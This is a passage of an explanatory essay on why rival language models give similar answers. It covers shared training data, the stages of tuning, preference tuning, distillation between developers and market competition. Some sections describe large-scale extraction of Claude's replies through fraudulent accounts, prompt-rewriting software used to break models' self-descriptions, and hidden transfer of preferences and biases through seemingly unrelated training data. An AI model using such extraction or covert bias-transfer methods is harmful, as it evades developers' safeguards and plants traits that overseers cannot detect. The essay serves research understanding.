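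Peter and colleagues used base models for comparison, so their design can show whether tuning narrows the range of solutions a model mentions, but not whether people would name a wider range. They also left out the strongest commercial models because collecting so many answers from them would have cost too much.

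## Does the likeness come from shared data or from similar tuning?

Rival models may bring up the same climate solutions because the web discusses those solutions most, or because companies tune their models to please similar judges. If shared web text is the cause, base models from different companies should already favour the same answers, and should still favour them after different kinds of tuning. If similar tuning is the cause, base models should give more varied answers, and the same base model should favour different answers when tuned in different ways.

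The two causes can also work together. In an invented example, two base models each compare time to a river in 30% of their answers and to a thief in 20%, and spread the rest thinly over dozens of other ideas. They give the same metaphor about 13% of the time (0.3² + 0.2²). If tuning raises each model's favourite to 85%, they agree at least 72% of the time. Pretraining gave the models the same favourite, and tuning made them use it often enough to agree most of the time. If one base model had slightly preferred the thief, the same tuning would have made them usually give different metaphors.

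### What is known about the shared data

Many pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. RefinedWeb consists of filtered Common Crawl pages, while the Pile and the Allen Institute's Dolma 3 combine such pages with other material, including scientific papers and code. Developers who start from the same archive still end up with different text because each filters it and adds other sources in its own way.

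Outsiders can't measure this overlap for the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish lists of the pages they used, their full filtering rules or how much of the text other models wrote. The open collections are the best available substitute.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political stances of documents in four training datasets: Dolma 3, the Pile, RefinedWeb and Dolmino 3, which the Allen Institute used for midtraining. The stances correlated at 0.96 on average, though the datasets differed in how strongly they leaned politically on some issues, such as economic policy. Two of the four come from the same institute, which probably raises the average.

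The Allen Institute's tuning data leaned the same way as the pretraining data, and the instruction examples leaned significantly more strongly on five of eight policy issues, including migration and the environment. If a finished model leans that way too, its stance alone can't show which stage produced the leaning.

### Answers after each stage of tuning

When a developer releases a copy of a model after each stage of training, researchers can examine the stages separately. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) did this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* with two model families from the Allen Institute. The institute pretrained OLMo 3 itself but built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of the 100 questions from the study by Jiang and colleagues and measured how similar each model's answers were to one another.

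| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers are already strikingly alike after instruction tuning and that later stages make them only modestly more so. That describes OLMo 3 well, but in Tülu 3 preference tuning raised the similarity score by about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72. If the two teams' scores are comparable, the Tülu models' answers scored barely higher than that before preference tuning. In all four models, though, the questions that drew the most uniform answers were nearly the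 same after instruction tuning as after the later stages.

These scores measure repetition within a model. Qiu and colleagues measured similarity between the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models at matching stages. The embedding distance between the two families fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference tuning and 0.164 after the final stage. Sentence matching and word overlap also showed the models becoming more alike. The tuning explanation predicts this, because the two families had different pretraining but the same institute tuned both. However, their use of headings and stock phrases became less alike.

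Some of the fall in distance comes from each model repeating itself more. In Fortier and colleagues' data, the distance between a model's own answers fell by about 0.06 during preference tuning, averaged over the two smaller models. The distance between models fell by 0.08, but a different team measured that with a different embedding model, so the two figures can't simply be subtracted. Still, the models' typical answers may have moved together by much less than 0.08.

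### What a few training examples can change

The stage-by-stage scores don't show whether instruction tuning creates the repetition or exposes preferences that the base model already had. To find out, Fortier and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They used 950 general examples that didn't ask for metaphors and 30 that did, with answers in the form "X is a Y". They kept the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and images that might go with them, out of the 30 metaphor examples.

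The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five topics, one image was clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its answers about hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of answers. The tuning examples contained none of these images, so these patterns probably came from pretraining. A less common format, "Like a Y, X is", produced similar but weaker patterns.

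Next, they added one example about each topic and tuned the base model again, using a different image in each of four versions. When the example used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%.

In the last version, the examples used food, such as a line comparing nostalgia to a cupcake from a closed bakery. The model adopted none of the food images and still compared nostalgia to a photograph in 46% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning can amplify a model's favourites but not introduce new ones.

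Two of their other results suggest that this is too strong. A food metaphor for time did take hold when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, under 1% of the examples. The food examples could also weaken a favourite without replacing it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a method that adjusts all of the model's weights, the photograph's share for nostalgia fell from 79% to 32%, though no cupcakes appeared. Each share comes from 100 answers, so small changes could be chance, but a fall of 47 points is too large for that.

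Commercial developers tune on far more examples, often millions, and nobody has tested whether seven copies would matter among that many. The experiment also covered only one base model and one kind of request.

### Base models that answer like assistants

Fortier and colleagues also looked for the favourites in untuned base models by giving them the start of a text to continue. After a plain introduction to a metaphor about time, Llama's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The answers became much more repetitive when the text began with an assistant's stock phrase, "Sure! Happy to help." The table shows the most common image for each topic in three base models after that phrase.

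| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Base models can therefore repeat themselves without any tuning, but different models don't always repeat the same thing. All three favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, and their images for hope were all sources of light. Their images for nostalgia had nothing in common. Llama and OLMo each had a favourite image for time that it gave in at least 85% of answers, but the favourites differed, so the two models would agree in at most 24% of cases.

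That difference seems to disappear after tuning. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor about time from each of the four OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models after each of the three tuning stages, and all twelve use a river. One answer per model at each stage is little evidence, but the river was also the dominant metaphor in the answers of the tuned models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. OLMo's most common metaphor seems to have been the thief before tuning and the river afterwards. If so, the models learned several popular metaphors in pretraining, and tuning helped determine which one they came to share.

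The prompt can also change the favourite. In another test, the researchers put three example metaphors before the text to be continued. With well-known examples, 82% of the metaphors about time used a river and 17% a thief. With less conventional examples, the river's share fell to 27%, and 71% of the answers used one of 26 other images.

A base model may also have trained on assistants' answers before tuning starts, as OLMo 3 did in midtraining. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to repeat itself because it had trained on more such text. A stock phrase from an assistant could then bring out habits that the model learned from those answers rather than from ordinary human writing.

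The researchers did not study the pretraining text in detail, but in a preliminary analysis they found that how often a metaphor appears there isn't enough to predict a model's favourite. The simplest version of the shared-data explanation, that models repeat whatever is most common on the web, therefore lacks direct support.

### How much variety each stage removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) includes the base model in its comparison. The researchers tested 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. They measured variety as the average embedding distance between answers, which is again a measure of repetition within a model.

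OLMo 3 has a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

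Both versions went through the same three kinds of training, so the method alone can't explain where variety disappears. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. In instruction tuning, the Think version learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two models. The Instruct version started from the Think version after instruction tuning and learned from another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the variety the Think version lost.

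That recovery shows that instruction tuning can do more than reveal the answers a base model was already most likely to give. But both versions ended with about a third of the original variety, so broader data affected the timing of the loss more than its size.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the loss came from giving fewer wrong answers and how much from less variety among correct ones. Less variety among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one programming test but 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. For stories, the effective number fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after tuning, but a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time.

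Another group of models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no instruction or preference tuning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but their stories were no better than the base model's. Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's answers, but here the versions that kept their variety were also less useful.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied the effect of preference tuning, mostly by comparing pairs of models with the same base, only one of which had been preference-tuned. In one task, each model simulated 150 people, who each named the colour they associated with 199 words, twice per word. The researchers compared how much the answers varied between simulated people with how much one person's two answers varied. If all the simulated people had the same associations, the two amounts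 would be about equal.

Real people scored 15.82 on this measure of individual difference, and no model came close. Models with preference tuning generally scored the same as their counterparts without it or lower, except for the Gemma models at higher temperatures. Answers also varied less after preference tuning in a second task, which included questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

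All the models had 7 billion parameters and are now old. Even the models without preference tuning gave much less varied answers about colours than people did, so preference tuning can't be the only cause of uniformity there.

### Four candidates with one outlook

Preference tuning could in principle make models more varied, because the people who judge the answers disagree with one another. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated why this disagreement doesn't reach the models. Most of the researchers work at Meta, and their project is called Community Alignment.

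They began by surveying nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. The team wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and prepared three answers to each. One answer was balanced, and the other two represented opposite ends of a value dimension. Each participant saw 20 of the requests in their own language and chose among the three answers and a fourth from Meta's Llama 3.3.

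The analysis covers the two dimensions that explain most of the differences between countries in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Each choice scored 0 at one end of a dimension, 1 at the other, and 0.5 for the balanced answer, and a person's score was the average across their choices.

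In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answer but spread widely in every direction. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o placed each answer on the same scales. In English, nearly all of every model's scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner. The team took the models' lowest score on each dimension as the edge of their area, and only 41% of people's scores fell inside it. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

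The 41% depends partly on the design. People chose from prepared answers, two of which took a clear side, while the models wrote their own. Each person's score also rests on few choices, since only about 14 of the 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, so chance accounts for some of the spread. But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

This common leaning limits what developers can learn from people's choices. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator has to choose by length or tone, and the developer never learns about the preference for a faith-based answer.

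Developers usually sample candidates independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent samples include at least one such answer only 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). This 15% matches the average the researchers found across the models. At least one answer reflecting survival values appeared in 30% of the sets of four.

The team proposes negatively correlated sampling, which makes each candidate response less likely to resemble the others in its set. They did this with a single prompt asking a model for four responses that represent diverse values. The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The models could therefore express these values but seldom did so by default.

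The researchers also tested whether the new candidates made it easier to teach a model particular values. They used prompts from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations about values, and had GPT-4o pick the candidate that best reflected a chosen value. When the candidates were independent samples, four training or prompting methods hardly changed the models. With the new candidates, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o judged both the training data and the results, this shows that the models learned GPT-4o's idea of each value, but not that real users would be happier with them.

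The original PRISM candidates came from 21 models but worked hardly any better than samples from one. Asking one model for variety supplied outlooks that the candidates from many models lacked. This is some of the most direct evidence that similarity between models can affect how developers train the next ones.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used their method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree.

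The study explains how preference tuning can preserve a narrow set of values even when annotators disagree, but not where those values came from. The models that produced the candidates had already been tuned, so their common leaning could have come from that tuning or from pretraining.

### What would separate the explanations for values

Fewer experiments have tried to trace values to a stage of training than have tried to trace ideas or variety. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, which developers make by further training a language model on people's choices. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave to every word or word piece in its vocabulary.

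Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama did. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The Gemma and Llama models themselves differed in the same way, including the versions with pretraining only. The difference persisted when the researchers trained new reward models from both families on identical preference data.

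This shows that a base model can affect values after tuning, but it helps explain why rivals differ rather than why they are alike. Both companies probably pretrained on much of the same web text, and their models still had different leanings. The gap was moderate, since on average about four of the ten highest-scoring words for the Llama reward models were also about relationships, compared with five for the Gemma ones.

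*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined models' internal representations and found that base models already represent moral foundations such as care and loyalty as separate concepts. Tuning strengthened or weakened these representations differently in each model family. But a model can represent a value without prioritizing it in its advice.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that tuning data had a large effect on the stances models take. They tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models separately on two instruction datasets, WildChat's real conversations and Alpaca's model-written task examples. They then asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

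Tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Tuning it on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supporting share by 15 points. The other models generally showed the same contrast between the two datasets. Base models from rival companies can therefore take on similar stances when developers tune them on the same examples.

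Later preference tuning on a standard dataset usually changed the stances less, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, which fits the argument of Zhang, Milli and colleagues about similar candidates. When Bhatia's team made a dataset in which the two answers did differ in values, preference tuning could change a model's stances much more.

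A study could test the two explanations by combining these designs. It would tune several base models on each of several datasets, then measure the values of every resulting model. The table gives invented results for how often each model recommends caring for a relative over taking a job.

| | Tuning data X | Tuning data Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 70% | 30% |
| Base model B | 66% | 34% |

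Here, changing the tuning data moves the result by 32 to 40 points and changing the base model moves it by 4, so tuning matters more. If changing the base model made the bigger difference, pretraining would matter more. Bhatia and colleagues used a similar design, but they measured stances on public issues, not the priorities behind personal advice, and left the influence of pretraining for later work.

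If all four combinations gave nearly the same answer, the table couldn't show why, because both base models might have learned it from the same web pages, or both tuning datasets might favour it. To find out, researchers would need a base model pretrained on deliberately different text, for example only text written before chatbots became common. Making one would be expensive because pretraining takes far longer than tuning.

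Even a complete experiment of this kind would show only what can make models alike. Explaining why GPT, Claude and Gemini are alike also requires knowing how similar the companies' tuning data and annotator instructions are, and the companies keep most of that secret.

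## Do models become alike by learning from one another?

A developer's secret tuning data may include answers that a rival's model wrote. In deliberate distillation, the developer sends questions to another company's model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) on the replies. A developer can also buy or download a dataset that somebody else produced with a model, or accidentally collect chatbot answers that people have posted online when it gathers text from the web.

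There is some public evidence of the second and third. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compares developers' published accounts of their training data. Microsoft said it trained early versions of its Phi models partly on synthetic "textbook" data. The paper also cites an estimate that models now write up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora.

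Training on a teacher's answers adjusts the student so that those answers become more likely. If x is a question, y the teacher's answer and p(y | x) the probability that the student gives that answer, the training minimises

−Σ log p(y | x)

over all the questions and answers. Suppose a teacher compares time to a river in 85 of every 100 answers. The sum is lowest when the student also uses the river 85% of the time, so a perfect student would copy both the teacher's favourite idea and how often the teacher repeats it. Real students fall short of this because they are often smaller and see few answers to each question.

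### What developers accuse rivals of

The main public claims about deliberate distillation come from companies that say rivals copied their models. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate, since companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but its terms forbid rivals from distilling Claude.

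According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Allen Institute used about 2.3 million model-written answers to instruction-tune its OLMo 3 Think model, so either MiniMax's or Moonshot's exchanges would be enough for a whole stage of tuning.

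Most of the alleged requests were for reasoning, coding and tool use, not opinions or creative writing. But DeepSeek allegedly also asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such grades to train a reward model, which would pass on Claude's judgment of what makes a good answer.

OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission.

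The alleged numbers have since grown. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation is common across the industry. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. In September, Anthropic reportedly accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. That figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*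 (2026), a short summary of another outlet's report.

These are all the companies' own allegations, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns as an argument for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It is in a good position to count requests to its own model, but even accurate records would not show which replies a rival trained on or how much those replies affected the rival's model.

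### Models that give the wrong name

Researchers without access to such records look for traces of a teacher model in the student's behaviour. Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried two approaches in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, first released in January 2025.

One study tested what models claim to be. A model trained on ChatGPT's replies may have learned sentences in which the speaker is ChatGPT. The researchers started with 50 questions, such as "Which team or company developed you?", and used software that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get past a model's usual self-description. Another model then checked the replies against the facts. The strict score is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model.

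Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never gave suspicious replies. DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave the most. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max each had a strict score of 0.25. Of Qwen-Max's false identities, 32% involved Claude.

The other approach compared answers to questions testing mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following. A judge model rated how closely each answer matched the style, logic and content of an answer from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with 5 as the highest score. The table also shows how much the answers' two-word phrases overlapped with GPT-4o's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

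| Model | Judged similarity to GPT-4o | Shared two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.240 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models, except Claude, Doubao and Gemini, show a high degree of distillation. Llama's answers were even less like GPT-4o's, but it sometimes gave a false identity, with a strict score of 0.082.

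Both signs are indirect. A model may give a false name because its training data included web pages where ChatGPT introduces itself. The base version of a small Qwen 2.5 model had a strict score of 0.208, while the tuned version scored 0.001. The researchers interpret this as more distillation in base models, but they acknowledge that pretraining data from the web is likely to contain other models' output. Tuning seems to have taught the model its proper name, but that is weak evidence about whether Alibaba used a rival's answers in the tuning.

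The test can also miss distillation. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed to learn from GPT, yet it did not have the highest score. Its answers mostly named Microsoft as its maker, alone or with OpenAI, and the researchers infer that Microsoft carefully chose the training examples about the model's identity.

Even when a model consistently identifies itself as another model, it might not have learned from that model. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, a 2026 study, researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT, had it write training data and removed every identity name from the data. A Gemma model trained on 100,000 of these examples ranked GPT first as its own identity, although its teacher was Qwen.

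To check the similarity scoring, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the test data. On one set of questions, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, so imitation does raise the score. But a high score doesn't prove imitation, because there is no baseline for models that never learned from GPT, and capable models will agree anyway on the many questions that have right answers. The two columns of the table also rank the models differently.

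### Habits in using tools

A more specific sign that one model learned from another would be a habit they share without needing to. In *When Agents Look the Same* (April 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for such habits in simulated customer service, where models use software tools to look up accounts, change orders and cancel flights. They compared models from eight companies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 tasks.

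Every model that cancels a flight must use the cancellation tool, so using it doesn't show that two models are alike. The researchers therefore excluded the tools that every successful model used on a task and counted only the optional ones. If a task has four optional tools and two models make the same choice on three of them, whether to use or skip each one, their agreement is 75%. A combined score averages this agreement with measures of the order in which models use tools and how they reuse the results.

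Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 82.7%, the highest of any model from outside Anthropic and close to the 83.0% of Anthropic's Opus 4.1. On optional tools alone, it matched Claude slightly better than Opus did, at 82.6% against 81.0%. In one exchange of goods, both Kimi and Claude first looked up the customer by email, which the task didn't require, while GPT-5 started with the customer's name and postcode. Both also often opened with "Excellent!" or "Perfect!".

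This fits Anthropic's claim that Moonshot targeted tool use, but the scores need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If every model independently used each optional tool 20% of the time, two models would still agree on 68% of the decisions (0.2² + 0.8²), about the same as the study's lowest agreement with Claude, 68.1%. Kimi K2 without extended reasoning agreed with Claude on only 70.2% of optional choices, 12 points lower than with it. The study's estimate that models from the same family agree 5.9 percentage points more often than models from different families is based on only two pairs within families and one pair across them.

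The team also ran a test with a known teacher, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 recorded Claude sessions. The student's combined similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which had not taught it, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. This is good evidence that the combined score responds to a particular teacher. However, the student's wording became more like that of both models, partly because the training made its responses more fluent in general.

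The student's similarity score with Claude was 0.72, still below GPT-4.1's 0.795. The score is more useful for tracking how one model changes than for deciding whether a company's finished model is a copy.

### What distillation passes on

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, May 2026) tested distillation on ordinary written answers. The teachers were a Qwen model and a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters each, and each student was a smaller model from the same family. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts and then answered 1,000 new ones.

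Distillation raised the average cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's answers from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama pair. Training the Qwen student on only 500 of the teacher's answers raised the similarity to 0.834, about three-fifths of the full gain.

Hasan then checked whether other programs could still tell student from teacher. One classifier was right 77.8% of the time for the original Qwen student and 59.8% after distillation, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, Hasan gave a Llama model both answers to a prompt and asked it to pick the teacher's. Among the cases where it picked the same answer in either order, its accuracy fell from 65.8% before distillation to 58.1% after. The remaining differences were clearest on requests for a particular style or format, prompts with typos or other noise, technical questions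 and coding.

Both students were small and came from the same family as their teachers, which probably explains why they started out so similar. The experiment shows that a high cosine similarity can coexist with differences that a simple classifier detects, but it doesn't measure how much a rival's model would change.

### Do values come with the answers?

The most obvious way for one model to pick up another's values is to train on answers that express them. When Bhatia and colleagues tuned Llama and Qwen models on ChatGPT's replies in WildChat, a set of real conversations, the models took more neutral stances on immigration. Developers who use such data for its style or helpfulness also get the stances unless they filter them out.

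It is less clear how much a model picks up from the model it learns from. When Lee and colleagues pressed Qwen-Max about its identity, it sometimes said that it would not play a role and then claimed to be Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own. They suggest that it had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

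In Hasan's experiment, the students usually gave cautious answers to sensitive questions but were less consistent than their teachers about the warnings they added. Raising the number of training answers from 500 to 4,000 made the Qwen student more similar to its teacher, but their agreement on when to refuse rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%. Students seem to learn the meaning of their teachers' answers more readily than when to refuse, at least in these small models.

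Developers who train a model on another model's outputs can also choose which of its traits to keep. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude rewrite politically sensitive queries so that they would pass censorship. If so, DeepSeek used a rival's model to serve priorities that the rival does not share. In the IssueBench study, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models differed most from the rest on Chinese politics.

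A model might pick up another model's values even from training text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning" in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student sometimes answered "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

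Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher sharing the same starting model. If two models begin with identical weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), training one to imitate the other's number sequences also tends to make the rest of its behaviour more like the other's. The effect did not appear between models with independent starting points. Rival companies pretrain their own models, so if this explanation is right, one company's model could not pick up another's hidden preferences from unrelated text.

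The effect also seems fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Before training, a Qwen student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training with an addition of a suitable size, it did so in 50.4%, but only when the test used the same introductory instruction as the training, which told the model it was Qwen. Without an introductory instruction, the figure was 12.9%. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

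Later studies dispute that teacher and student need a common starting model. In the Qwen-to-Gemma experiment described above, preferences for animals and plants passed between the two companies' models, though more weakly than within a family. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work in which a dataset of merely concise answers carried biases across model families, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) varied the starting weights, pretraining text, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not need to share any of them.

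Hidden transfer between rivals is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it makes commercial models more alike. A liking for wolves is also very different from a ranking of moral values, and the opinions stated openly in ordinary answers seem a much more direct way for one model to pass its values to another.

### Learning from a mixed web

In distillation, a model learns from a specific teacher, but models can also learn from one another by training on web text that includes their output. Vu and colleagues simulated this with three copies of a small Meta model. They first tuned one copy on science questions, another on school mathematics and the third on a different set of science questions. Over 15 further rounds, each copy trained on a mixture of its original data and new text generated by all three.

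Without the model-generated text, each model was worse at the others' specialities. On one task, a model had an average error score of about 3, while the specialist scored about 2. When half the training data came from the models, the first model's score also fell to about 2. The models had become more alike because each had learned the others' specialities. Vu and colleagues present this as both a benefit and a drawback.

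A simplified version of their theory shows how far such mixing could go. Suppose company A's model would use the river metaphor 80% of the time if trained only on A's own data, and company B's model would use it 20% of the time if trained only on B's. Each company then trains its model on half its own data and half a pool of text that the two models wrote in equal amounts. The pool's rate is 50%, so A's model moves to 65% and B's to 35%. Further rounds change nothing, because the pool's average stays at 50%. The gap falls from 60 points to 30. In general, it shrinks by the share of the training data that models wrote.

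If A's model is far more popular and writes 90% of the pool, the gap still ends up at 30 points, but nearly all the change is in B's model, with A settling at 77% and B at 47%. A widely used chatbot could make its rivals more like itself in this way, even if their developers don't intend to copy it.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the training data was written by models. If that share were 5%, the same arithmetic would leave a gap of 57 points. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and developers can filter the text or give some of it more weight. The experiment measured performance on test questions, not ideas or values, and all three models started as copies of the same model. Vu and colleagues say much more work is needed to establish how much this process, rather than other causes, makes models alike.

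### How much of the likeness could this explain?

Distillation better explains why some pairs of models are especially close than why rivals in general are alike. In the open-ended comparison by Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's answers were among the closest to those of both GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. Lee and colleagues also found DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max to be among the models most like GPT-4o. Hasan's student models gained 0.06 to 0.07 in similarity from a few thousand answers, which is over half the difference between the least and most similar pairs in Jiang's comparison. The studies used different models and prompts, so this shows only that distillation could produce differences of about the right size.

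Similarities shared by all the models are harder to attribute to copying. Llama 3.1 70B had the least GPT-like answers in the January 2025 study, but its political stances in IssueBench were still very close to those of GPT-4o-mini. The river metaphor also dominated among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although earlier versions of Claude and Gemini showed few signs of distillation. Chatbot text on the web could still have entered all of these companies' training data, and developers may have learned to hide signs of distillation.

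Comparing a company's successive models would be more informative than another overall similarity score. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is true and MiniMax trained on the replies, traits found only in the new Claude should appear in later MiniMax models but not in earlier ones.

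## Does competition among developers produce diversity?

Developers who train on one another's output make their models more alike. But they also compete for the same customers, and a firm that offers the same thing as its rivals has to share the market with them. Whether this leads developers to build different models depends on how many firms compete and what customers reward.

### When a minority answer finds a supplier

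Suppose answer A to a question satisfies 60% of users and answer B satisfies a separate 25%. Each firm offers one answer, and firms that offer the same answer split its users equally. Two firms will both choose A and get 30% each, because a firm that switched to B would get 25%. Together they serve 60% of users, although they would serve 85% if one of them chose B. A third firm would get only 20% from A, so it chooses B, and the three firms together serve 85%.

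The smaller the minority, the more firms must enter before one serves it. If B satisfied only 9% of users, the first six firms would all choose A, since even the sixth would get 10%. The seventh would do better with B, because A would give it only 8.6%. Few companies make leading assistants, so an outlook with a small following could easily have no supplier.

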